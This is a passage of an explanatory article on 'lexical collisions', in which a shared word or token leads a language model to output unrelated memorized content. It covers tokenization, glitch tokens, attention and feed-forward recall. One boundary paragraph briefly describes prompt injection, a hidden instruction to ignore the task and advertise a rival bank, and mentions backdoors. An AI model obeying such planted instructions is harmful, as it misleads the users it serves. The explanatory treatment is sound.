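# Lexical collisions in language models: when a matching word brings up unrelated memorized content

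## What is a lexical collision?

A lexical collision happens when a word, name or phrase in a prompt leads a language model to produce content unrelated to the task, because the same wording appears in unrelated text from its training. For example, a model asked about one Linda might write about a different Linda from its training text. "Lexical collision" is not an established research term, and researchers have no single name for the behavior.

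### Prediction, prompt and weights

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the words so far. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text so far is "so long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, and "wasn't" almost zero. To write, the model picks a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and predicts again. It can answer questions this way because answers tend to follow questions in the text it was trained on.

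Language models process text as tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word or a few characters. Most common English words are single tokens, but a 12-word German sentence in one textbook takes 27. The surface form of a word or phrase is its exact string of characters or tokens, regardless of meaning. "Bank" has the same surface form whether it means a financial institution or the side of a river.

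Each candidate token first receives a raw score, its logit, which can be any number. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, write it this way:

p(y | s) = exp(f(s, y)) / Σ exp(f(s, y′))

Here, s is the text so far, f(s, y) is the logit of token y, and the sum runs over every token y′ in the vocabulary. Because of the exponential, a modest change in a token's logit can change its probability a lot. Suppose a token has a 1% chance of coming next, and something in the prompt adds 3 to its logit while the others stay the same. Its odds rise by a factor of e³, about 20, and its probability rises to about 17%. If the model then outputs that token, it becomes part of the text used for the next prediction, which makes the words that usually follow it more likely. A matching word can therefore bring back a whole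 passage by raising the probability of only the first token or two.

The logits depend on the prompt and on the weights, which are the numbers that training sets inside the network. In pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after each prediction to make the correct token more likely. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Instruction tuning, a form of fine-tuning, uses requests paired with good responses and is largely what keeps a model on task. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce an early failure by a model that had not been instruction-tuned. When asked to translate "The small dog" into French, it wrote "The small dog crossed the road," which is a plausible continuation of the text but not a translation.

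A prompt changes the context and the temporary values inside the network, which last only until the conversation ends. It doesn't change the weights. Unless a tool such as web search adds text to the context, any specific detail in the output that wasn't in the prompt must have come from the weights.

*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) describes memorization of a training sequence, roughly, as the model giving that sequence unusually high probability. Extraction is narrower because it also requires a prompt that gets the model to reproduce the sequence. A model can therefore have memorized a passage that no prompt reliably brings out. Collisions can also bring up a fact in new words or the answer to a well-known puzzle, so "memorized content" here means text, facts or answers stored in the weights, whether word for word or not.

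Sun and colleagues point out that OLMo-7B, an open model, was trained on about 3 trillion tokens, far more than it has weights, and that most long sequences of tokens in that data occur only once. The model cannot store a separate continuation for each sequence, so they expect some of its predictions to depend mostly on a fragment of the prompt.

### A working definition

An output is a lexical collision when three conditions hold together:

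1. The prompt and some learned text share a surface form, such as a word, a name or a phrase.
2. Content tied to the other source of that form appears in the output.
3. The task neither asks for that content nor is helped by it.

Content that meets the last condition is called off-task content. Without that condition, the definition would include most of what language models do well. For example, when someone asks who wrote *The Origin of Species*, the words of the title should bring up Darwin.

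"Collision" already has several other meanings in related work. In *"PRISM" Is Not All You Need*, Ning, Li and Kong (2026) use "name collision" for separate papers that carry exactly the same label, and they found 148 AI-related papers named PRISM. In *What If Chinese Were Latinized?* (2026), a homophone collision is a set of Chinese words that share a Latin spelling, such as the words for "rights" and "power". *Zero-Shot Attribution for Large Language Models* (2025) applies the word to two token sequences that decode to the same string. *Hidden APIs in Language Models* (2026) uses the exact phrase "lexical collision", but as part of a label for control data, which includes groups of prompts that ask one question in different words. These meanings all concern labels, spellings or test sets, and none requires a model to output anything off-task, though a shared label could plainly lead to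 such output.

### Linda at the bank

In an invented example, a bank employee pastes a customer's complaint into a chat window and asks for a two-sentence summary. The customer writes that a teller named Linda closed her window while he was still counting his money, and he wants a fee refunded. The model summarizes this correctly, then adds a paragraph explaining that Linda is more likely to be a bank teller than to be a bank teller and a feminist, and that people who judge otherwise commit the conjunction fallacy.

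The lecture belongs to another Linda. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described a fictitious woman of 31, single, outspoken and very bright, who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They asked 142 undergraduates which was more probable: that she was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second answer drew 85% of them. It cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, and the probability of two things together never exceeds the probability of either alone. The puzzle became famous, so the training text of a large model presumably contains many passages where "Linda", "bank teller" and "conjunction fallacy" stand close together. (Researchers have also given models the puzzle itself, as in *A Peek into Token Bias* (2024), but there the fallacy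 is the task.)

The invented reply meets all three conditions. The complaint and the puzzle share a name and a job title, the output contains material from the puzzle, and a branch manager has no use for that material. Meeting these conditions doesn't prove that the shared words caused the material to appear, because the model might add a lesson on probability to every complaint it summarizes.

A replacement test checks whether the suspected word is needed to produce the unrelated content. We replace it with a word that lacks the unwanted association, leave the rest of the prompt unchanged, and run the request again. The changed prompt is called a matched control. In the invented case, the lecture disappears when "Linda" is changed to "Susan", so the name was needed to produce it.

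A word may be necessary to trigger the unwanted output without being sufficient. If "Linda" does nothing in a complaint about a plumber, and changing "bank teller" to "cashier" also removes the lecture, then the trigger is the combination. Sun and colleagues allow for this by testing subsequences, which are sets of tokens that keep their order but need not be adjacent. They place pieces of the original prompt in many different surrounding texts and measure how often the same unwanted output returns. A model that samples its words may also omit the lecture on one run by chance, so a test needs repeated runs and statistics.

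Names suit the replacement test because a teller's first name has no bearing on a refund. Ordinary words are harder to replace because few have an exact equivalent, so a new word may change the task as well as the spelling. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) used a model to paraphrase the test queries while preserving each one's goal, intent and constraints. One set of paraphrases departed as far as possible from the original wording, and another avoided the particular tokens that raised the probability of the responses under study. In the privacy task, misaligned answers became somewhat rarer but remained much more common than in the base model. Shared words were therefore at most part of the cause in that task, and a replacement test has to allow for this kind of result.

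### Cases near the boundary

An ambiguous word causes a lexical collision when the prompt makes its sense clear but the output includes content tied to another sense. If a prompt describes a man slipping down a muddy bank into a river and the output mentions his overdraft, that is a collision, because the overdraft is connected to the prompt only by the spelling of "bank". If the prompt says only "describe the bank", a model that describes a building with tellers has made a reasonable guess, and this is ordinary ambiguity because the prompt leaves the sense open.

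There is some evidence that models represent a word's spelling separately from its meaning. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, compared the internal activity of nine models on pairs of sentences. Pairs that used the same word with two different meanings produced more similar activity than pairs that expressed the same meaning with two different words. In GPT-2, a small older model, this difference shrank from the early layers to the late ones but did not vanish. Similar internal activity does not show that a model will output a wrong word. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) offers more direct evidence, using prompts that give a familiar word a temporary local meaning, as a contract might. The usual meaning interfered in all 11 model settings, and the familiar continuation may still have extra probability even when a model gives the requested answer. That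 extra probability makes a collision more likely, but under the definition above, a collision occurs only when the content reaches the output.

Copying a word from the prompt is not a lexical collision, because it brings in nothing from another source. If the summary repeats "Linda" five times, the repetition may be clumsy, but the name was already in the prompt. You can also learn little from copying about what a model's weights store. Cooper and colleagues told an instruction-tuned model to repeat 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 from outside it, and it reproduced both at the same rate. Copying can also make it hard to tell whether an apparent collision is real. In *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) report a prompt in which a woman gives a man "the green light" for a project and he later mails out invitations. GPT-3.5 made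 the envelopes bright green. The literal sense of "green" may have influenced the output, or the model may have reused a word that was already there.

The same researchers describe the hardest case to classify, an association that may not need a shared string. After "He likes koalas. His favorite food is", GPT-4o continued with "eucalyptus leaves". They call this semantic leakage, the influence of an irrelevant word's meaning on the output. Their control prompt omits the koalas, so it tests whether mentioning them matters but not whether the spelling does. The string "koalas" often appears near "eucalyptus" in text, so the string alone could have triggered the answer. A replacement test would describe the animal without naming it. If the model still answered "eucalyptus leaves", the association would come from the idea of a koala, and the case would not be a lexical collision. Gonen and colleagues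 also found leakage across languages, which suggests that meaning causes at least some of it.

A lexical collision is different from a hallucination, which Jurafsky and Martin define as the generation of factually incorrect text, especially where a model makes up people or facts. The lecture on the conjunction fallacy is a collision even though everything in it is correct. A made-up court ruling that matches nothing in the training data is a hallucination but not a collision. Some outputs are both. Sun and colleagues start from a text about a successful singer born in New York and add that he never watched *The Lion King*. This makes the model more likely to name Elton John, who wrote songs for the film but was not born in New York. That answer is wrong and seems to be triggered by the film's title, although ruling out semantic leakage would require a prompt that refers to the film in other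 words.

Last, suppose someone adds an instruction in tiny print to the complaint, for the model to ignore the request and recommend a rival bank. This is prompt injection, in which someone inserts malicious commands into a prompt or hides them in data. The resulting advertisement is off-task, but it isn't a lexical collision because it came from the context and not from another source in the weights. The model also responds to the command's meaning, so an attacker could reword it completely and get the same result. A backdoor is harder to classify, because someone has trained the response into the weights and tied it to a chosen input pattern.

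Research on parts of the phenomenon goes on under other headings:

- tokenization, which determines the strings that different words share
- verbatim memorization, the subject of Cooper and colleagues and of *What is verbatim memorization?*
- lexicality, the influence of wording on a model's internal representations apart from meaning, as in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026)
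- semantic leakage, and contextual entrainment, a model's tendency to give higher probability to any token already in its prompt
- overshadowing, in which a strong association overrides more relevant parts of a question
- altered versions of famous riddles
- people and things that share a name
- priming, in which newly trained text changes answers to unrelated prompts with similar words or themes
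- backdoor triggers

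## How do different words come to share tokens?

A lexical collision starts when tokens in the prompt match tokens in some text the model has learned. Before the model runs, a program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which may have from 32,000 to more than 200,000 entries. Training adjusts each token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the network. Two words that share a token also share its embedding, so training on text that uses one word changes the numbers the model uses for the other.

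### Byte-pair encoding on a tiny corpus

Most modern tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, originally a data compression method. *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. The algorithm splits a body of text into words and the words into bytes, which for plain English means letters. It counts every adjacent pair, merges the most frequent pair into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches the size the developers chose. The tokenizer then applies the learned merges to new text.

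Suppose the whole corpus consists of "car" four times, "bar" three times, "pet" three times, "net" twice and "carpet" twice. The first four merges go like this:

| Merge | Most frequent pair | Count | New token | "carpet" becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a + r | 9 | ar | c, ar, p, e, t |
| 2 | e + t | 7 | et | c, ar, p, et |
| 3 | c + ar | 6 | car | car, p, et |
| 4 | p + et | 5 | pet | car, pet |

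"Carpet" now consists of "car" and "pet", although carpets have nothing to do with cars or pets, because the algorithm counts letters and has no information about meaning. Words that never occurred in the corpus can share pieces too. For example, "scar" splits into "s" and "car".

Further merges reduce the overlap. The fifth merge creates "bar", and soon afterwards "carpet" becomes a single token. Frequent words usually become single tokens, while rare words remain split into several. Real tokenizers also tend to mark the space before a word, so "pet" at the start of a word and "pet" inside "carpet" are usually different tokens.

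A tokenizer can split words into pieces that look arbitrary. The tokenizer for Llama-2-7b, an open model from Meta, splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", and "patrolling" into "pat" and "rolling" (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024, *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*).

### Shared spellings and shared pieces

Words in two languages can share a token, just as the two meanings of "bank" do. "Brand" means "fire" in Dutch, and a tokenizer built on both Dutch and English text normally has one entry for the Dutch word and the English word.

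Rare names share smaller pieces. Llama-2-7b's tokenizer splits "Calgary" into "Cal", "g" and "ary", each of which turns up in many other words. (Personal names that are one letter away from another word cause a different problem, which belongs with shared names.)

Capitalization has the opposite effect, giving one word several token sequences. In Llama-2-7b, "Hawaii" is two tokens and "hawaii" is four, and the two sequences share only the final "i". Some n-gram memories, which store content under short runs of tokens, merge such variants on purpose. Changing only a word's capitalization is a useful way to test a suspected collision, because it keeps the word but changes most or all of its tokens.

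### How a model puts a word back together

Several experiments indicate that the network's early layers combine the pieces of a split word, such as "Cal", "g" and "ary", a process that researchers call detokenization. If the rest of the network had to work with the pieces separately, rare names would cause constant trouble. A layer is one stage of the network's calculation, in which attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones and a feed-forward network then transforms the numbers at each position. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) recounts early evidence of detokenization, a set of neurons that responded to "Libertarian" when it was split into "Libert" and "arian".

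*From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model represents a whole word at the position of its last token. The researchers inserted the model's internal numbers from that position in place of X in the prompt "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)". With numbers from layers 5 to 7 of Llama-2-7b's 32 layers, the model wrote out the complete word 64% of the time. For 22.6% of multi-token words, numbers from no layer produced the word. The model may lack a stored form of those words, though it could still handle them in ordinary text in some other way.

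Information about the separate pieces also fades. Feucht and colleagues trained small classifiers to identify nearby tokens from the model's internal numbers. At the last piece of a word or name, the classifiers quickly became unable to recover the pieces over the early layers. This should limit collisions, because the "he" in "northeastern" is unlikely to bring up its own associations once the network has overwritten it.

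Models sometimes fail to assemble a word's tokens into the whole word. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) split words that normally have one token into two and compared each split word with the intact one. When they split "advanced" into "ad" and "vanced", Llama-2-7b continued with words like "technology", much as it does after the whole word. When they split it into "advance" and "d", the model continued with "raft" and "iet", as if it had begun to write "draft" or "diet". Splitting "median" into "media" and "n" led to "nation". The model's top prediction matched its prediction for the intact word 78% of the time in the fifth of splits it assembled best, and 24% of the time in the fifth it assembled worst.

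Researchers traced the process by copying activity between runs. Splitting "poor" into "po" and "or" worked well, while splitting "error" into "err" and "or" worked badly. They copied the second layer's attention output at the last piece from runs that worked into runs that failed, which moved the failed runs 53% of the way towards the other word. Attention thus carries a signal from the first piece, and the feed-forward network combines it with the last piece. The same two steps appeared in all 12 models they tested.

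When the model fails to assemble a word from its tokens, it therefore treats the last token as the start of a different word. This produces a few stray letters rather than a memorized passage. However, the experiment leaves out rare names, the words that matter most here, because they have no single-token version to compare with. Its results don't show how often the model fails to assemble "Calgary" in this way.

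### Does vocabulary shared across languages do harm?

Researchers can test the effect of shared tokens by training the same small model on two languages, with and without the sharing. In *False Friends Are Not Foes* (2025), Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues paired English with each of six other languages and trained four models per pair, 24 in all. The two languages shared either all the tokens they naturally have in common, none of them, the half with the most similar meanings, or the half with the least similar meanings. The researchers then trained each model, in English only, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and tested it in the other language, where guessing would be right about 33% of the time.

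| Tokens shared with English | Accuracy in Spanish | Accuracy in Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| All | 74.6% | 61.3% |
| Similar meanings only | 74.0% | 61.1% |
| Different meanings only | 74.6% | 49.4% |
| None | 42.7% | 32.9% |

Any sharing of tokens between two languages helped, even when the shared tokens had different meanings. But for Turkish, Chinese, Arabic and Swahili, when only tokens with different meanings were shared, the models' internal representations of those tokens were more alike across the two languages than those of tokens with similar meanings. This did not happen for Spanish and German. Kallini and colleagues attribute the difference to context, which does less to counteract a misleading shared token when the languages are far apart. A shared token can therefore lead a model to represent unrelated meanings as similar, which is the sort of confusion a collision would need,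 even though sharing still helps the model overall.

In *Is Cross-Lingual Transfer in Bilingual Models Human-Like?*, Škrjanec, Winther and colleagues (2026) tested whether a word's wrong meaning interferes with reading. They trained small models on Dutch and English and measured how predictable words like "brand" were in Dutch sentences. They expected interference, but when the two languages shared an embedding for such a word, the models gave it a higher probability than a comparable word that exists only in Dutch. Frequency explained most of the effect, since a shared embedding receives training from both languages. The experiment did not measure what the models would write after the word, so a model could give "brand" a high probability and still go on to write about trademarks.

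Direct questions about meaning give mixed results. Tanwar, Oke and Chakraborty (2025), in *Multilingual LLMs Struggle to Link Orthography and Semantics in Bilingual Word Processing*, asked models from 2023 and 2024 whether pairs of words in two languages meant the same thing. For identically spelled pairs with different meanings, such as English "gift" and the German word for "poison", three Llama models and Mistral were right at most 8.8% of the time, almost always answering that the meanings were the same. Showing the same string twice invites this mistake, so the result is not strong evidence that spelling overrides meaning. In another test, Tanwar and colleagues named the language and offered two definitions, one of them the word's meaning in the other language. The models then did about as well on these words as on words that mean the same in both languages, so the competing meaning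 misled them no more than an unrelated one did.

### Glitch tokens

The shared tokens discussed so far have all had plenty of training, but some tokens get almost none. Developers usually fix the vocabulary before they train the model, so a string can be common enough in the tokenizer's data to get its own token but hardly appear in the model's training data. The model then never learns what to do with that token. In 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins drew attention to these "glitch tokens" with a post named after one of them, SolidGoldMagikarp. In 2024, Sander Land and Max Bartolo published an automated way to find them from a model's embeddings and tokenizer.

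Byte-pair encoding also leaves glitch tokens behind. In the toy corpus, after the fifth merge creates "bar", every "ar" is part of "car" or "bar", so the token "ar" never appears by itself again. A real example is "rastructure", an intermediate step in forming "Infrastructure" in the tokenizer of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B.

Newer detectors test how a model behaves. GlitchMiner, which Zihui Wu and colleagues published in 2026, uses gradients, the slopes calculated in training, to search for tokens that a model cannot repeat. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) instead tested every entry in the vocabularies of ten models. Each model had to repeat the token, spell it and count its characters, and between 12% and 20% of entries failed at least one test. This criterion is broad, because a model can miscount the letters of a word that it otherwise understands well. Depending on the model,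 15% to 29% of the failures involved only counting.

The repair in the same paper helps explain the cause. Tang and colleagues first tried deleting the merges that produce glitch tokens, which fixed 37% of them in Llama-3.1-8B and 41% in Qwen3.8-27B but also damaged normal words. Without "rastructure", for instance, the tokenizer could no longer build "Infrastructure", and the model failed on the resulting three pieces. GlitchPatch instead keeps the merges and searches in advance for another way to split each glitch token into normal tokens. It checks that the model handles the new split, and swaps it in only where the glitch token appears in the input.

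This repair fixed 85% of glitch tokens on average, compared with 71% for the best earlier method, without changing the model. It also keeps the letters in the prompt the same, so it is in effect a matched control at the level of tokens. Most of these failures must therefore come from the token rather than the string it spells.

Glitch tokens mostly cause garbled copying and wrong answers, but one of the paper's examples comes closer to a collision. A model described an icon library when asked about "fort awesome", with a space, but described a game about building forts when asked about "fortawesome", which is a single glitch token. The second reply is fluent but off-task, and "fort" seems to have shaped it. The example doesn't show whether the game exists in the training data or the model made it up.

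### Chinese tokens from spam

A string can also be too common. In 2024 Tianle Cai found that GPT-4o's vocabulary contained Chinese phrases from pornography and gambling sites. Zhang and colleagues then had six experts examine all of its Chinese tokens longer than two characters. The experts judged 773 of them (46.6%) polluted. Of these, 459 related to gambling and 219 to adult content, while the rest included phrases such as "watch online". OpenAI used the same vocabulary in later models, including GPT-5. GPT-4's older vocabulary had no such tokens. The researchers checked the other vocabularies with a fine-tuned model and search results, and the highest count among them was 118.

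Many of these tokens look harmless, so the panel had to search for phrases online before labeling them. One token, for example, reads "green grass" but is also the name of a pornography app.

The models handle these tokens badly. GPT-4o correctly explained 88% of normal Chinese tokens but only 44% of polluted ones, and could repeat 96% of the normal ones but only 54% of the polluted ones. GPT-4 Turbo, which splits the same phrases into more ordinary pieces, repeated all of them. Because GPT-4 Turbo is a different model, this comparison is less controlled than the one in GlitchPatch, but it supports the same conclusion.

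Zhang and colleagues found that when a prompt contained a polluted token, the reply tended to contain other polluted tokens. They argue that spam pages repeat these phrases next to each other, so pretraining links them, and later training on cleaner text never teaches the model what they mean. In a public dataset, they found an otherwise normal news page with one gambling phrase inserted 67 times, at the top and bottom. Their explanation is plausible, but they could not inspect OpenAI's data to confirm it.

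The researchers could only estimate how much spam GPT-4o's Chinese training text held. Byte-pair encoding tends to create tokens for frequent strings first, so a token's position in the vocabulary roughly indicates how frequent it is. From this, they estimated that the Chinese name of one adult film actress appeared about 2.6 times as often as a common polite form of "hello", and that pages related to her made up about 0.5% of the text. When they mixed such pages into a public dataset at that share and built a new tokenizer, the name landed at position 181,497, compared with 185,946 in GPT-4o's vocabulary.

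Polluted tokens and glitch tokens fail the same repetition test for different reasons. A typical glitch token has few associations of any kind, while a polluted token has strong associations, all with the same narrow kind of page.

### Clusters in the output weights

Tokens can also become linked at the network's output, where the model calculates a logit, or score, for each possible next token by comparing its final internal state with that token's row of weights. Tokens with similar rows get similar logits. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) used singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the main directions in a table of numbers, to list the tokens most strongly associated with each direction.

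In Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, the tightest cluster is text from old English printing with the long "s" that looks like an "f", as in "itſelf". In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the tightest clusters are Korean characters that share little besides their script. Other Qwen clusters contained words that Miyashita declined to print, both before and after instruction tuning. A related score picked out a known Chinese glitch token in OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B.

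These clusters show that training history leaves groups of tokens linked for reasons other than meaning. Miyashita suggests that a small disturbance in a loosely related cluster could bring out an unrelated word, but this remains a guess because the analysis is based only on the models' weights, without running them.

### Which of these can cause a collision?

A token can bring up unrelated content only if it has strong associations with that content and those associations persist past the early layers. In shared pieces, they usually don't persist. The "pet" in "carpet" has associations of its own, but the network normally replaces them with those of the whole word, and when this fails the result is a broken continuation. Glitch tokens usually lack strong associations because the model has hardly seen them.

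Whole words with two meanings, within one language or across two, are better candidates for lexical collisions than shared parts of words. Each meaning appears in its own body of text, but the spelling is identical, so the model can only tell them apart by context. The bilingual experiments show that sharing a token can blur two meanings, but they don't show a model drifting into the wrong subject.

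The polluted Chinese tokens come closest, because the unrelated content reaches the output. But the prompts in those tests contained only the token and an instruction to explain or repeat it. A stronger test would put "green grass" into an ordinary Chinese sentence about a lawn, ask for a summary, and then repeat the request with the phrase split into separate characters. If spam appeared only in the first version, the token would be the cause.

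## How does a transformer look up what it has stored?

Most language models are transformers, which have two kinds of layers that can connect a matching word to unrelated content. Attention layers retrieve information from earlier in the prompt, and feed-forward layers hold much of what the model learned in training. Both compare the current text with a large set of keys and return whatever is attached to the keys that match, so either can match the wrong key.

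### Queries, keys and values

At each token position, a transformer keeps a vector, which is a long list of numbers that every layer adds to. An attention layer contains several heads that run in parallel. Each head uses the vectors to calculate a query for the current position, plus a key and a value for that position and every earlier one. It scores a position by multiplying the query and the key entry by entry and adding up the results, which gives their dot product, q · k. Softmax, the same function that turns logits into probabilities, then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

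weight of position i = exp(q · kᵢ / √d) / Σ exp(q · kⱼ / √d)

output = Σ (weight of position i) × vᵢ

d is the number of entries in each key, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing with d.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out that an attention head makes two separate calculations. The queries and keys determine which positions the head draws on, or "attends to", and the values determine what it retrieves from them. A key can therefore match on one feature, such as a surname, while the value also carries others, such as a job title and a date.

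A bank's staff list might contain two entries, "Paul Moreno, security, back Monday" and "Elena M., branch manager, back Thursday". Someone pastes the list into a prompt and asks when Ms. Moreno will be back. If each entry counts as a single item, Paul's might score 6 because the surname matches, while Elena's, the right one, scores 5. Changing the question to say "Ms. Moreno, the branch manager" would then raise Elena's score by 2, to 7.

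| Question | Score, Paul | Score, Elena | Weight, Paul | Weight, Elena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ms. Moreno" | 6 | 5 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| "Ms. Moreno, the branch manager" | 6 | 7 | 0.27 | 0.73 |

The weights depend only on the difference between the scores. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring item a weight of 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or 0.73, whether the scores are 6 and 5 or 106 and 105. In the first row, the head's output is mostly "Monday" with some "Thursday" mixed in, and later layers might still correct it.

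### When attention becomes nearest-neighbour lookup

Nearest-neighbour lookup means finding the stored item most similar to a query and returning what is attached to it. Attention instead returns a weighted average over all the items. But if training makes the queries and keys larger, the gaps between scores grow. Multiplying both scores in the first row by five turns a lead of 1 into a lead of 5 and raises the weight on the wrong item from 0.73 to 0.99, so the head returns almost only what is attached to that item. If all the vectors have length 1 before this scaling, the highest-scoring item is also the nearest, since the squared distance between two such vectors is 2 − 2(q · k).

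Bhattamishra, Hahn and colleagues (2024), in *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures*, calculated how much scaling a lookup needs. In their construction, a query's dot product with the right key is at least 3/4, and its dot product with any other key is at most 1/4. Multiplying the query by a factor η gives the right item, among N others, a weight of at least

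exp(3η/4) / (exp(3η/4) + N exp(η/4))

This reaches 3/4 when η is 2 ln(3N), which is about 16 for a thousand items and 30 for a million. They used related methods to prove that a small two-layer transformer can do nearest-neighbour lookup. A recurrent network would need to grow in proportion to the length of the input, because it has to compress everything it has read into a fixed-size memory. These are existence proofs, so they don't establish whether training would find the necessary weights.

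Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *One-Layer Transformer Provably Learns One-Nearest Neighbor In Context*, proved that training can teach a single attention layer to look up the nearest match in a simple case. The prompt contains labeled points on a sphere followed by an unlabeled one. Gradient descent, the standard training method, drives the error to zero, so the layer outputs the label of the point nearest the unlabeled one. It also does this on differently distributed points, except where a point with another label is almost as close as the nearest one. To make the proof possible, they merged the query and key weights into one table, fixed the values, and started training from a specially chosen state.

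Wu and Cao (2026), in *One-Layer Transformers Provably Learn In-Context K-Nearest Neighbor Prediction…*, proved a limit on the same kind of layer. A majority vote among the three nearest items would protect against one false match, but a single layer will get some of these votes wrong, whatever its weights. The same holds for any larger odd number of neighbours, up to nearly the whole list. The layer can compute the vote correctly if it writes out intermediate steps, picking one neighbour at a time and excluding those it has already picked.

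Soft attention pools some evidence across items. If three right items score 5 each and one wrong item scores 6, the right items together get a weight of 0.52. Tripling all the scores sharpens attention and cuts that combined weight to 0.13. Sharper attention therefore makes a lookup more precise when the highest-scoring item is right and more damaging when it is wrong.

### Lookup within the prompt

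The items in these proofs are all in the prompt. The best-understood lookup of this kind in language models is the induction head, which Elhage and colleagues found in small transformers with two attention layers and no feed-forward layers. Suppose a prompt mentions Calgary twice, each time as "Cal", "g" and "ary". When the model reaches the second "Cal", it can complete the name as follows:

1. In the first layer, a different head has already copied information about each token to the position after it. The position of the first "g" therefore contains a record that "Cal" came before it.
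2. In the second layer, the induction head's query matches keys that record a preceding "Cal", so the head attends to the first "g".
3. The head copies "g" to the output by raising its logit.

The same steps then lead from "g" to "ary". If the current token hasn't occurred before, the head attends to a marker at the start of the text and adds almost nothing. Elhage and colleagues found that the heads could also find earlier copies in sequences of random tokens repeated three times, so the text doesn't have to mean anything for the match to work.

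Such copying plausibly contributes to contextual entrainment. It can also prolong a lexical collision by repeating an off-task phrase already in the output, but it isn't a collision itself.

Larger models also copy by meaning. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that carry a whole word or name at once. They copied one head's output from a run where a name appeared twice into a run where it did not, and measured whether the name's second token became more likely two steps later. The heads with the largest effect, which they call concept induction heads, attended to the last token of a multi-token word, where the model has usually combined the word's tokens. Token induction heads, which copy one token at a time, attend to the next token to be copied. The two groups hardly overlapped in any of the four models tested.

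The researchers then disabled each group by replacing its outputs with average values. Without the concept heads, Llama-2-7b became worse at translating lists of words and at giving synonyms and antonyms, but it could still copy. Without the token heads, it could still translate but could no longer copy nonsense. It could copy ordinary English words after either change, since it could use either route to copy them. When asked to copy whole sentences with 32 token heads disabled, the model paraphrased them, sometimes dropping a phrase or changing a preposition. Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression. The results were less clear for Pythia-6.9b, and the separation was weaker for single-token words.

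This gives a model two ways to match text in its prompt, only one of which depends on the exact tokens. A wrong match between concepts would look more like semantic leakage than a lexical collision.

### Recall from the weights

The lecture on the conjunction fallacy would have to come from the weights, because the bank complaint doesn't mention the fallacy.

The simplest stored associations don't require any layers. Every transformer has a direct path from a token's embedding to the output, and Elhage and colleagues note that this path tends to store common pairs, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama". The path raises the score of "Obama" after any "Barack", so the rest of the network has to counteract it when the text is about a different Barack.

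Feed-forward layers can store more complicated associations. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) write the layer, leaving out a constant, as

FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

where x is the vector at the current position, each row of K is a key, and the same row of V is the attached value. The function f sets negative scores to zero. Each key with a positive score contributes its value in proportion to that score. This resembles attention, but the keys and values here are weights, so they are the same for every prompt. There is also no softmax, so a false match adds its content without taking any weight away from the right matches.

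To find out what the keys respond to, Geva and colleagues sampled 10 of the 4,096 keys in each layer of a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. For each key, they collected the 25 sentence beginnings from the training data that scored highest, and asked graduate students in language processing to describe any recurring pattern. The students found at least one pattern for every sampled key.

In layers 1 to 9, most patterns were shallow, and the sentence beginnings that activated a key often shared only their last word. For example, one key in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", whether the subject was music or the German military. In layers 10 to 16, more of the patterns were based on meaning. One key in the last layer responded to passages that were all about television shows but had no wording in common. Some keys combined wording and meaning, such as one in layer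 6 that responded to military text ending in "base" or "bases".

The students' labels were partly a matter of judgment, so the researchers also ran a mechanical test. For 1,600 keys, they removed the first, last or a random token from the texts that activated each key. Removing the last token reduced the scores most, but it had less effect in the upper layers, as one would expect if keys there depend less on exact wording.

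The values were harder to interpret. When the researchers converted each value into a ranking of possible next tokens, the top token rarely matched the one that followed in the key's highest-scoring training text. In the upper layers the two matched up to 3.5% of the time, far above the 0.0004% expected by chance. In the lower layers they almost never matched.

A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the keys in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of every value that contributed to it. Recall in this model was therefore mostly a sum of many partial matches, usually with no single entry that held the answer.

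This could explain why a collision sometimes needs a combination of words. Suppose the word "conjunction" has a 1% chance of coming next, and "Linda" and "bank teller" each activate keys that add 2 to its logit. Either one alone raises the probability to about 7%, and both together raise it to about 36%. In a real model, the contributions may not simply add, because a later layer can respond to the combination itself.

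### Skip-trigram bugs

In the smallest models, researchers can trace some wrong matches directly to how an attention head stores associations. Elhage and colleagues analyzed transformers with one attention layer and no feed-forward layers. Each head in such a model acts like a table of skip-trigrams, which are patterns of an earlier token, the current token and the next token. For example, if "keep" occurred earlier and the current token is "in", the head makes "mind" more likely to come next.

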